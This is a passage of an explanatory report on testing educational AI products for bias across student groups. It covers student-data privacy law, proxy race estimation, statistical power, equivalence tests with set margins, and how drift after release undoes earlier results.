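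In the best-known real case, recounted in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Buolamwini and Gebru compared how often commercial face recognition systems made mistakes on women with darker skin and on men with lighter skin. The women fared worse, by as much as 34 percentage points. A check by sex alone would have averaged darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and understated the problem. In medicine, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) found gaps between combinations of race and gender that separate checks had minimised or hidden.

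Checking race alone can even give the wrong answer about which racial group has larger errors within a subgroup. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) examined predictions made from the COMPAS court data and found larger errors for the racially privileged group overall, but among men the errors were larger for the other racial group.

A vendor can rarely check every combination of groups. Five racial categories, two sexes, and a yes or no for disability, low income and English-learner status make 80 combinations. The made-up district has 2,400 students who need help, an average of 30 per combination, which is too few for a firm conclusion about most of them. The vendor can instead name in advance a few combinations it has reason to worry about, and treat any checks of the rest as exploratory, with the same safeguards against chance results.

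### What the label "English learner" hides

Some groups are too broad even before anyone combines them. "English learner" covers both beginners and nearly fluent students, whatever their first language. Gayed's essay scorer favoured speakers of some first languages over others, and Stowe and colleagues found that AI-text detectors flagged non-white English learners more readily than white ones. An average for all English learners would obscure both differences. "Disability" is also too broad, since it covers both dyslexia and deafness.

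English learners also leave the group as they improve, which changes the comparison even if the product stays the same. Suppose 200 English learners need help with reading, and the product misses 30 of the 100 beginners and 10 of the 100 advanced students, or 20 percent in all. If the school then stops counting 50 of the advanced students as English learners and nothing else changes, the product misses 35 of the remaining 150, or 23 percent. The vendor would report that its product had got worse for English learners, although it works the same for every child as before.

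The students who left now count among the "other students", so the comparison group has changed too. A gap can therefore look wider because teaching succeeded or because many beginners arrived in one year.

The remedy is to report results by level of English and to use each student's status on a set date, such as the first day of the school year. For comparisons over several years, a vendor can also report on everyone who has ever been an English learner. That group still includes students who have become proficient in English, but its results become less informative about beginners as the share of former learners grows.

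### Why vendors often lack the data

The district holds the student records. Under FERPA, a US law, a school must have a parent's signed and dated consent before it discloses personal information from a student's records, unless an exception applies. In written testimony to Congress, Venzke counts 16 exceptions and calls them narrow.

The "school official" exception could cover a bias test run by the vendor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) allows a district to treat a company as a school official if the company does work that employees would otherwise do and the district directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records. The company must also obey limits on using the records and passing them on. Another exception covers studies that an organisation carries out for a school to validate predictive tests or improve instruction. These studies need a written agreement, according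 to a handout from Kennesaw State University.

FERPA is therefore less of a barrier than Whitmer and Beiting suggest, at least when the test serves the district that supplies the records. A vendor that wants to pool records from 50 districts to improve a product it sells elsewhere has a weaker case under FERPA for using them.

Districts also have a reason to refuse requests that they could lawfully grant, because they would carry the legal risk of a test that the vendor wants. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Making EdTech Companies Liable Under FERPA* points out that the law makes schools fully responsible for their vendors' compliance, and that the federal government can withdraw a school's funding over a violation.

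The vendor cannot easily bypass the district by asking students directly. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. Parents may well refuse to tell a software company their child's race or disability, or never answer the request.

### Three ways to measure without handing over the records

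The best alternative is for the district to run the test inside its own systems. The vendor sends a list of student ID numbers and scores. The district adds each student's group and spring reading result, runs the vendor's calculation and returns only the counts, so its records never leave the district. The remaining errors come from those records, which may be out of date or may define a group differently than a neighboring district does. Districts with enough staff to do this are probably larger or richer than others, so their results may not hold elsewhere. The vendor also cannot tell from counts alone why its product missed a particular child.

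A vendor can instead recruit a panel of families who agree to share their details, but these families may differ from those who decline. Suppose the reading product misses 10 percent of struggling readers in group A and 25 percent in group B. Group B has 800 struggling readers, and the product misses 15 percent of the 400 whose parents read English well and 35 percent of the 400 whose parents do not. If 60 percent of the first set of parents consent and 20 percent of the second, the panel will include 320 of these students, of whom the product misses 64, or 20 percent. If the panel represents group A accurately, the measured gap will be 10 points instead of 15 because the families the product serves worst are underrepresented. Translating the consent form would help more than recruiting more families in the same way.

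A vendor can estimate the gap between groups from school averages without personal data, because schools publish the make-up of their student body. The vendor compares its error rate at schools with different shares of group B. Suppose the product misses 25 percent of struggling readers in group B and 10 percent of other struggling readers at two schools. If group B makes up 10 percent of the struggling readers at the first school and 50 percent at the second, the product misses 11.5 percent of all struggling readers at the first and 17.5 percent at the second. Dividing the 6-point difference in miss rates by the 40-point difference in group B's share gives the correct gap of 15 points.

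Now suppose the second school has old tablets, which raise the miss rate by 4 points for everyone there. The same calculation gives 10 / 0.4 = 25 points, and the vendor wrongly attributes the effect of the tablets to group membership.

The Dutch audit also relied on averages, but the conditions for using them were unusually good. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. Those three facts determined the risk score, so students with the same combination got the same score. But two classmates who use a reading product can get quite different scores, and an average for their school cannot distinguish between them.

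### Guessing group from names and addresses

When nothing better is available, a vendor may guess. The standard American method combines two clues, the racial make-up of people with a given surname and where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60 percent of people with a student's surname are Black and 40 percent are white. One in 1,000 Black Americans and one in 4,000 white Americans live in the student's area. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the area gives 0.0006 for Black and 0.0001 for white. The first number is 86 percent of the total, so the method gives the student an 86 percent chance of being Black.

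Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74 percent were Black, and of those it labelled white, 86 percent were white. But it labelled about a third of all Black voters as white.

Mistakes like these usually make the measured gap smaller than the true one, because each guessed group contains some members of the other. In the reading product example, the true miss rates are 10 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B. Suppose the vendor is right about 90 percent of the struggling readers it places in group A and 70 percent of those it places in group B.

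- Guessed group A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5 percent missed
- Guessed group B: 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 10 = 20.5 percent missed

The measured gap is 9 points instead of 15. In general, if a and b are the shares of the two guessed groups who really belong to them:

Measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

A vendor that knew a and b could recover the right answer by dividing by 0.6. But the formula holds only if errors in guessing students' groups are unrelated to the product's errors, which is doubtful when the guesses are based on addresses.

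Suppose the product misses 30 percent of struggling readers in the north of the district and 10 percent in the south, whichever group they belong to. The north has 600 struggling readers from group B and 200 from group A, and the south has 200 from group B and 1,400 from group A. The true miss rates are 25 percent for group B and 12.5 percent for group A, a gap of 12.5 points. A vendor that assigns everyone in the north to group B and everyone in the south to group A will measure miss rates of 30 percent for group B and 10 percent for group A. The measured gap is 20 points, although under the formula it should have shrunk to about 8.

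Xin and colleagues found both effects when they compared car insurance prices.

| How they assigned race | Black–white gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Voters' own reports | $2.66 |
| Guessed race, counting only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| Guessed race, as an auditor would use it | $3.42 |

Mixing alone would have cut the measured gap by about a third, but both the guesses and the prices depended partly on neighbourhood, which pushed the final figure above the true one. Because these effects work in opposite directions, a vendor that sees only a gap calculated from guesses cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and others showing that such data generally support only a range of possible gaps.

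A vendor can reasonably guess which groups students belong to when deciding which districts to approach for a proper test. But those guesses are a poor basis for telling a district that a product works equally well for everyone, and a surname doesn't indicate whether a child has a disability.

### What Article 4a of the EU AI Act permits

European law normally forbids organisations to process especially sensitive personal data, including data on ethnic origin, religion and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, to make an exception for finding and correcting bias. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

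The article lets the provider of a "high-risk" system, in this case the vendor, process such data as far as strictly necessary to meet its duties on bias. It gives the same permission to organisations that use these systems, such as schools, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They must be looking for bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. For this wider circle, the article expressly creates no duty to test. Everyone who relies on it must meet six conditions:

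- No other data would do the job, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
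- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions fit awkwardly with how schools buy software. On a plain reading, a school cannot use this article to pass its data on ethnic origin to the vendor, which is a reason to test inside the school's own systems. The rule on deletion also makes it harder to repeat a test on the same students. Some comparisons need no exception, however. As Holstege and colleagues point out, age and gender are not specially protected categories, so only the ordinary data protection rules apply to a comparison of boys and girls.

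In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the exception in principle but objected that the Commission's draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". They wanted to limit the exception for ordinary systems to cases where bias could do serious harm, and asked for examples of such cases. They also found it unclear whether the draft imposed a duty to look for bias, and insisted that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors.

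The final text restored "strictly necessary" and settled the question of duty. The only examples in its introduction are tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, which are little help to a school. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that forthcoming guidelines from the Commission and the Board will cover bias detection and include concrete examples.

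### Privacy and the cost of not measuring

Parents have good reasons to keep a child's ethnicity or disability from a software company. Hackers may steal the data, or another company may buy the vendor and use the data for other purposes. Someone who obtained a list of children from immigrant families could use it to do them serious harm. These risks fall on the same children the test is meant to protect, and their families have no guarantee that the vendor will fix any bias it finds.

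But the Dutch case shows what can happen when nobody measures bias. DUO's algorithm did not use migration background, yet its bias against students with a non-European background went unnoticed for more than ten years, while it assigned risk scores to more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. The EDPB and EDPS accept that processing sensitive data creates extra risks, but warn that undetected bias may pose a wider risk to the people a system is used on, and even to society.

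The reply is a convincing argument for measuring, but a much weaker one for giving vendors the data. DUO's auditors never saw individual students' migration backgrounds. Statistics Netherlands produced the counts in a secure environment, rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld any group smaller than ten. Those counts were enough to reveal the bias, though rounding and withholding would hide a very small group.

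An American district can do the same for race, sex, disability and English-learner status, which it already records. The privacy objection is harder to answer for facts that nobody has recorded, such as the dialect a child speaks at home, because the test would create the sensitive record. For such facts, a panel of consenting families is the better choice despite its bias. In either case, the district should first get the vendor to commit in writing to what it will do if it finds a gap.

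## How many students it takes to show that performance is equal

Suppose a small district runs the vendor's calculation and reports that the reading product wrongly flagged 6 of the 60 students in group B who did not need help and 32 of the 320 in group A, a false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups. The vendor can truthfully say that it found no significant difference, and a buyer may well take this to mean that the product works equally well for both groups. But with only 60 such students in group B, the difference would probably not have been significant even if that group's true rate were 15 percent.

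Finding no significant difference between groups of students is weak evidence that a product performs equally well for them, unless the test could have detected a difference. Showing that the difference is smaller than, say, 3 percentage points would support a stronger claim, but it requires a different test and usually more students.

Researchers often mistake finding no difference for showing equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical studies that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 67 percent, researchers claimed equivalence because a significance test had found no difference. Only 23 percent used a suitable test with a limit fixed in advance. Education may be no better. Borchers (2025) notes in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* that studies reporting fair models have typically not considered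 whether they had enough data to find bias.

### Margins of error

A district that tests all its students knows exactly how many the product wrongly flagged this year. It is less certain how the product will treat similar students next year, because this year's rate is partly luck. The margin of error measures that luck:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of students)

The made-up district has 1,200 students in group B who do not need help. If the product flags 10 percent of them, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 11.7 percent. If we repeated the test on many samples of similar students and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. If the product flags the same percentage of the small district's 60 students, the margin of error is about 7.6 points and the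 interval runs from 2.4 to 17.6 percent. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of students, so halving it takes four times as many students.

These counts should include each student only once. A tester learns less from ten essays by one student than from ten essays by ten students, because the product may make the same mistake on all of one student's essays.

In *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) simulated a model with the same error rate for everyone and tested it on 1,000 students. When one group had only 10 members, its measured false positive rate ranged from 11.5 percentage points below everyone else's to 18.8 points above, even after excluding the most extreme tenth of the runs.

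They also tested a real model that predicted which college students would graduate. A false positive was a student who was predicted to graduate but dropped out. The false positive rate was 67.9 percent for women and 61.6 percent for men, a gap of 6.3 points with a 95 percent interval of −2.8 to 15.3. The dataset had 3,630 students, but the comparison used only the dropouts in the test data, about 210 of each sex.

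Choi and colleagues are too generous in suggesting that one might cautiously read a wide interval containing zero as a sign of fairness. The interval in their own example also contains a gap of 15 points, and they warn that a non-significant result is an absence of evidence.

### Statistical power

Power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of students required. To tell a false positive rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent, with groups of equal size:

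Students per group = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² = 683

The 1.960 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.842 sets the power. A common variant of the formula, which assumes that both groups share a single rate when it sets the false alarm threshold, gives 686 students per group. A vendor would need about 2,500 students per group to tell a rate of 10 percent from one of 12.5 percent.

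Only students who should not be flagged count towards the 686. In the made-up district, 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B do not need help, so the test would take about 860 students from group A and 1,140 from group B. Detecting the same gap in false negative rates would take about 3,430 students from group A, because only 20 percent of them need help.

The power to detect a difference depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. The made-up district, with 1,200 such students in group B and 6,400 in group A, would almost certainly detect a difference between rates of 15 percent and 10 percent. The small district, with 60 in group B and 320 in group A, would detect it only about one time in five. Adding students from group A would hardly help, because the rate for the 60 students in group B would be just as uncertain.

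### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap and looks for evidence of one, so a vendor that tests very few students will usually "pass". An equivalence test assumes that the gap is too large, and the vendor has to produce evidence that it is not. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for audits of insurers for this reason.

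The test needs an equivalence margin, the largest gap that counts as small enough. No test can show that a gap is exactly zero, since, as *Through the looking glass* explains for medical trials, that would require an infinite sample. The standard method is called two one-sided tests. With a margin of 3 points, it works like this:

1. Assume that group B's rate is at least 3 points higher than group A's, and test whether the data contradict this.
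2. Assume that group B's rate is at least 3 points lower, and test that too.
3. Conclude that the rates are equal within 3 points only if the data contradict both assumptions, each at the 5 percent level.

Suppose the made-up district measures a false positive rate of 11 percent in group B and 10 percent in group A. The standard error of the gap, its typical chance variation, is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 1,200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 6,400), or 0.98 points. The measured gap of 1 point is 2.04 standard errors below the upper limit of 3 and 4.1 above the lower limit of −3. Both distances exceed the required 1.645, so the product passes.

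The same verdict can be reached more quickly by calculating a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap and checking that all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent chance of error, one at each end of the interval. Huang and Hooker add two other verdicts. The product fails if the whole interval lies outside the margin, and the information is insufficient if the interval crosses either limit of the margin.

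| Students who should not be flagged (B, A) | False positive rate (B, A) | 90 percent interval for the gap, in points | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test, 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 320 | 10 percent, 10 percent | −6.9 to 6.9 | No significant difference | Insufficient information |
| 1,200, 6,400 | 11 percent, 10 percent | −0.6 to 2.6 | No significant difference | Pass |
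| 1,200, 6,400 | 15 percent, 10 percent | 3.2 to 6.8 | Significant difference | Fail |
| 12,000, 64,000 | 11 percent, 10 percent | 0.5 to 1.5 | Significant difference | Pass |

The small district has too few students to pass, even though its measured gap is zero. The last row, with ten districts' worth of data, shows a real difference of about 1 point. That difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, but it is well within the margin.

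Narrow margins take a lot of data. If the true false positive rate is 10 percent in both groups, an 80 percent chance of passing requires:

| Equivalence margin | Students per group who should not be flagged |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 617 |
| 3 points | 1,713 |
| 2 points | 3,854 |
| 1 point | 15,415 |

If the true gap is 1 point, the number of students needed for a 3-point margin rises to about 2,900, because only 2 points are left to absorb sampling error. Tests also need more students when the outcome is rare. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, calculate that an equivalence test of recall needs about 1,200 people when a quarter of them have the outcome, but 30,700 when 1 percent do. Because few students drop out, a vendor of dropout predictions will find it much easier to show equal false positive rates than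 equal recall.

### Measures that chance can only push up

When a vendor measures the gap as group B's rate minus group A's, chance is as likely to make it too low as too high. But chance tends to make ABROCA too high, because ABROCA counts the area between two groups' ROC curves as positive whichever curve is higher, so random differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

Borchers and Baker measured the effect by simulating a model with an AUC of 0.8 in both groups, so that the true ABROCA was zero.

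| Students in the test | Median ABROCA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 students, 95 percent of the results fell within a range whose lower end was 0.03. A researcher who mistook that range for a confidence interval would conclude that the model was biased. Chance inflated ABROCA further when one group was much smaller than the other or when one outcome was rare.

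Borchers looked for a standard statistical distribution that would show how large an ABROCA chance can produce, and none fitted. The solution was a permutation test, which uses the data themselves:

1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Keep every student's score and outcome, but shuffle the group labels at random.
3. Calculate ABROCA again, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that gave a higher ABROCA than the real groups did. That share is the p-value.

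If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a value above the real one, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. In the made-up district, where a larger share of group B needs help, a tester should shuffle the group labels separately among students who need help and those who do not, so that each shuffled group keeps its own base rate.

The test has low power at the sample sizes common in education research. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, it reached 80 percent power only for AUC gaps of 0.1 or more. For a gap of 0.05, even 2,000 cases were not enough. When Borchers split the groups or the outcomes 90 to 10, power stayed low even with 2,000 cases and a gap of 0.1. A small, non-significant ABROCA from a typical study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a model is fair.

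A different test might need fewer students. *FairTree* (2026) compared two methods for finding groups with larger prediction errors. One, a permutation test, had almost no power to detect moderate gaps that the other often detected. But *FairTree* did not test either method on ABROCA.

Sampling error inflates any average of absolute gaps. Suppose a product has a true false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups, and a vendor measures it on 100 students per group in each of many schools. The gaps will average about zero if the vendor keeps the plus and minus signs, and about 3.4 percentage points if it drops them. With 1,000 students per group in each school, the average without signs falls to about 1.1 points.

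Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the same problem affects the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups and the variance of performance across groups. In their simulations, dividing 5,000 people into more equal-sized groups inflated the measures more. A vendor that compares 2 sexes and 40 first languages may therefore find a larger spread by language than by sex, even if the product works equally well for students of every first language.

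For the variance, they subtract the part that chance should produce:

Corrected variance = measured variance − average of the groups' squared standard errors

Suppose four groups have 100 students each and false positive rates of 6, 9, 11 and 14 percent. The variance of these rates is 11.3, and subtracting the average squared standard error of 8.9 leaves 2.4. The square root of 2.4 gives a typical spread between groups of about 1.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for the raw rates.

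Bootstrapping, or drawing new samples at random from the data to see how much a result varies, does not fix the problem by itself. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical performance, the usual 95 percent bootstrap interval for the variance never contained the true value, zero. After they corrected for noise in the original data and the extra noise from resampling, the interval contained zero in over 99 percent of runs. Choi and colleagues recommend bootstrapping for small groups, which is reasonable for a gap that can be positive or negative, but a vendor should not use it in the same way on ABROCA.

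### Testing many groups at once

With a 5 percent false alarm rate, a vendor that checks all 80 combinations of student groups should expect about four significant gaps even if the product treats everyone equally. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98 percent. (Testing the same groups every month creates a similar problem.)

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 80 tests, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0006. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less, but distinguishing a rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent then takes about 1,580 students per group, more than twice as many as before.

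Few subgroups are close to that size. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical prediction models, estimated that detecting a 5-point gap would take about 8,000 patients per group. The number is probably that high because few of its patients had the outcome being predicted. None of its 78 subgroups had that many patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

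How strict a test should be depends on what happens after an alarm. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, use one set of tests to certify a violation, when the main worry is a false accusation, and another to screen for problems early, when the main worry is missing one. A vendor can do both by first screening all 80 combinations with a test that raises an alarm easily. It can then check the flagged combinations on other students with a strict test, as the auditors of the Dutch student finance algorithm did.

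Testing more groups makes it harder to show that a fair product is equal for all of them. Suppose a product must pass a test for each of ten groups before its vendor can claim that it is equal within 3 points for all ten. If the claim is false, at least one group falls outside the margin, and that group has at most a 5 percent chance of passing its test, so no correction for false alarms is necessary. But a fair product with an 80 percent chance of passing each test has only about an 11 percent chance of passing all ten, if the tests are independent. To have an 80 percent chance of passing all ten, it needs about a 98 percent chance on each.

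### Pooling districts and years

Borchers suggests pooling data across sites when groups are small. Twenty districts with 60 students each in group B have 1,200 between them, enough for a margin of error of 1.7 points. But adding up the counts assumes that the product behaves the same way everywhere. The tester should at least compare the groups within each district and then average the gaps. Otherwise, a district where the product works badly for everyone can look like bias against whichever group is concentrated there.

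A hierarchical model is a compromise between trusting each district's own figures and treating all districts as one. It estimates how much the true rates vary between districts, much as the corrected variance does, and then pulls each district's result towards the average:

Estimate = w × district's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = variance between districts / (variance between districts + variance from chance)

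Suppose group B's average false positive rate is 10 percent across districts and the true rates typically vary by 3 points. The small district measures 20 percent among its 60 students. Chance variation for 60 students is about 3.9 points, so w = 3² / (3² + 3.9²), or roughly 0.37. The district's estimate is then about 14 percent, and its margin of error shrinks from 7.6 points to about 4.7. A district with 1,200 students and the same result would have an estimate of about 19 percent, because its data are much more reliable.

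This is usually an improvement, since most extreme results from small districts are partly luck. But it is a mistake if the small district really is different. For example, its English learners may speak a language that is rare elsewhere and that the product handles badly. The model can't account for this, so its estimate of 14 percent would understate a true rate of 20. The model changes results most for small, unusual communities.

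An average can also hide gaps in opposite directions. If the product flags group B too often by 5 points in half the districts and too rarely by 5 points in the other half, the pooled gap is zero. The vendor should therefore publish the average, the spread between districts and, where privacy allows, each district's raw counts.

Pooling data from several years raises the same questions and adds two problems. A child who appears in three years of data is still one child, and if the model has changed in the meantime, the earlier data come from a different product.

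Hierarchical models are often Bayesian, meaning they combine the data with a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes another Bayesian method, which it reserves for small combinations of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) says that Bayesian estimates may be more accurate but do not support the same analysis as a confidence interval. The result for a very small group depends heavily on the starting assumption, so the vendor should show the district how the result changes under a different one.

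### The four-fifths rule as a margin

Vendors who want a ready-made margin may use the four-fifths rule. It comes from a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline, under which an employer may face an investigation if it selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most selected group. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives the version common in machine learning, which makes this a pass mark by requiring the ratio of the two selection rates to be at least 0.8.

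The rule gives the wrong answer about the reading product when it is applied to flag rates. The product's error rates are equal in both groups, but its flag rates of 24 and 38 percent give a ratio of 0.63. A perfect product would have an even lower ratio, 0.5.

Watson and colleagues apply the rule to error rates, requiring a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and find that the result can depend on which rate a tester uses to describe the same errors. The first version of the reading product missed 10 percent of struggling readers in group A and 25 percent in group B. Recall was therefore 90 percent in group A and 75 percent in group B, and the ratio of 0.83 is within the limits. The ratio of the false negative rates is 2.5, far outside them. The choice of rate also affects how many people the test needs. If recall is 75 percent in both groups, Watson and colleagues need 1,230 people to show equal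 recall and 11,067 to show equal false negative rates.

They used the rule only so that others could compare their results, and they cite critics who call it woefully inadequate for this purpose. The employment guideline describes when an investigation may begin, and it was not designed to certify that a system is fair. Huang and Hooker combine the 0.8 ratio with a 5 percent limit on the price gap, but the 5 percent limit is so much tighter that the 0.8 ratio never decides the result.

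A margin in percentage points avoids this asymmetry, because a 15-point gap in recall is also a 15-point gap in the false negative rate. But when errors are rare, even a small margin can allow one group's error rate to be several times another's. An AI-text detector that wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest students in one group and 2 percent in another would meet a 3-point margin, although the second rate is four times the first. The margin for a detector should therefore be a fraction of a point, or the vendor should promise a maximum false positive rate for every group.

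### Who should set the margin

Statistics can show how many students are needed to test a given margin, but not how large a gap is acceptable. *baymedr*, a guide to software for such tests, leaves that decision to experts in the field or to regulators. Borchers also declines to propose a margin for ABROCA, a choice that should involve practitioners and policymakers and depend on the stakes and cost of the intervention.

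The vendor should not set the margin alone, because a wide margin makes its product easier to sell. The district is a better choice because it knows what a flag leads to and has to answer to families, including those in the smaller groups. A small district may not have anyone who can do this work, so a state education agency could publish a default for each kind of product and let districts demand a tighter one. Whoever sets the margin should do so before seeing the results. Watson and colleagues show how to calculate the narrowest margin an existing dataset can support, but they intend the margin to be chosen first. Otherwise, a vendor with little data could call a 10-point margin reasonable just because its product could not pass a narrower one.

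The margin is easier to choose when it is expressed as a number of children. In the made-up district, each extra point on group B's false negative rate means eight more struggling readers go without help, so a 3-point margin allows up to 24 more. Watson and colleagues reason the same way about cancer. If a model finds 95 of 100 cancers in one group, the four-fifths rule would allow it to find only 76 of 100 in another, and they doubt that any clinician would accept that. If a clinician could accept at most five fewer, the ratio would have to be about 0.95.

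Medicine also sets an upper limit on the margin. According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, it should be smaller than the smallest benefit over a placebo that earlier trials of the standard treatment support. Suppose a trial found that the reading product raises the share of struggling readers identified by 10 percentage points over teachers alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 14 points. The margin for missed readers should then be below 6 points, because with a wider one the product could pass the test even if group B got no benefit from it.

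Singh and colleagues suggest another starting point for the margin, the unfairness that existed before the model. This baseline is useful for deciding whether a product makes things worse, but it would be a poor permanent standard. If teachers used to miss struggling readers in group B 15 percentage points more often, a product that did the same would pass under a 15-point margin.

One objection to any margin is that it officially accepts some inequality. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that even a small bias may compound injustice when a model is used on many people, which is a good reason to set a tight margin and publish the interval along with the verdict. A more practical objection is that the smallest groups will nearly always get "insufficient information", which could tempt vendors to stop including them in tests. Huang and Hooker do not count that verdict as a pass, and it should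 lead to more data collection or to a next step agreed in advance. For the 60 students in the small district, that could mean pooling their results with those from other districts and having a teacher check the product's decisions until there are enough data.

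## Why a test passed before release can stop being true

Suppose the reading product passes an equivalence test in the made-up district before any school relies on it. The district had plenty of students and chose the margin in advance. The result still describes one version of the product, one year's students and one threshold. The argument for testing again during use has four premises:

1. Whether a product performs equally well for two groups depends on the students and on how the school uses it, as well as on the model.
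2. The students, the use and the model all change after release.
3. The gap between groups can grow while overall accuracy holds steady, so a vendor that tracks only accuracy can miss it.
4. Nobody can work out the new gap from data collected before release.

If these premises are true, a vendor cannot claim that its product works equally well for different groups of students today unless it has tested the product recently. The last premise is the weakest, because a vendor can forecast some changes.

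Researchers call changes in the data drift. Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024), in *Is it Still Fair?*, distinguish three kinds, which look like this for the reading product:

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The mix of exercises that students hand in | The chance that a student with given exercises needs help | More students arrive from abroad |
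| Concept drift | The chance that a student with given exercises needs help | The mix of exercises | The district raises the pass mark on the spring test |
| Target drift | The share of students who need help | What the exercises of struggling and other readers look like | More children fall behind after a long school closure |

The kind of drift affects which measures of equality change. Under target drift, for example, error rates can stay equal while precision changes. If the share of group A who need help rises from 20 to 30 percent, and the product still catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, precision in group A rises from 67 to 77 percent. The precision gap with group B shrinks from 17 points to 7, even though the product is no better than before.

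### More recent arrivals in one group

Group B has 1,200 students who do not need help with reading. Some are recent arrivals, children who moved to the country within the past year. The product wrongly flags 20 percent of the recent arrivals and 8 percent of the rest, perhaps because it mistakes the recent arrivals' short English sentences for weak reading.

| Group B students who do not need help | Recent arrivals | Wrongly flagged | Others | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate for group B |
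|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 200 | 40 | 1,000 | 80 | 10 percent |
| Two years later | 600 | 120 | 600 | 48 | 14 percent |

When recent arrivals grow from one sixth of group B to one half, the group's false positive rate rises from 10 to 14 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. Group A's rate stays at 10 percent, so the gap grows from zero to 4 points and the product no longer meets a 3-point margin.

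Overall accuracy barely changes. The product made 1,240 mistakes on the district's 10,000 students before release and makes 1,288 now, so accuracy has fallen from 87.6 to 87.1 percent. If the false positive rate in group A had fallen to 9.25 percent over the same two years, accuracy would not have changed at all, even though the gap between groups would be almost 5 points.

The product never worked equally well for recent arrivals, but there were previously too few of them in group B for this to show in the group's average. The vendor could correctly reply that its product treats each kind of child exactly as it did before, but that is a weak defence.

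### When the same work means something different

A product learns a link between students' work and their later results, and that link can weaken for one group sooner than for another. Suppose the product used to miss 20 percent of struggling readers in both group A and group B. Then a quarter of the 800 struggling readers in group B start using an AI writing assistant for their classroom exercises, which makes them look like better readers than they are. The product now misses 60 percent of these 200 children and still misses 20 percent of the other 600. In total it misses 240 children, or 30 percent of the struggling readers in group B. If hardly anyone in group A uses the assistant, a gap of about 10 points has opened between the groups.

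A change to the reference label can also make an earlier test result out of date. If the district raises its pass mark, students who would have narrowly passed before now count as needing help, and the product did not flag most of them. The false negative rate will rise more for the group with more students just above the old mark.

### New thresholds and prompts

Schools can also invalidate a test result by changing a setting. In the earlier example of two groups of eight students, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 made the groups' equal error rates unequal, although the ranking of the students stayed the same.

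Products that run on a language model have no single threshold, but changing the vendor's instructions to the model can have a similar effect. Suppose teachers complain that an essay scorer is too lenient, and the vendor adds a sentence telling it to be stricter about grammar. English learners will probably lose more points than their classmates. An edit like this takes a minute, and the vendor may not think of it as a new version of the product.

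### A new underlying model

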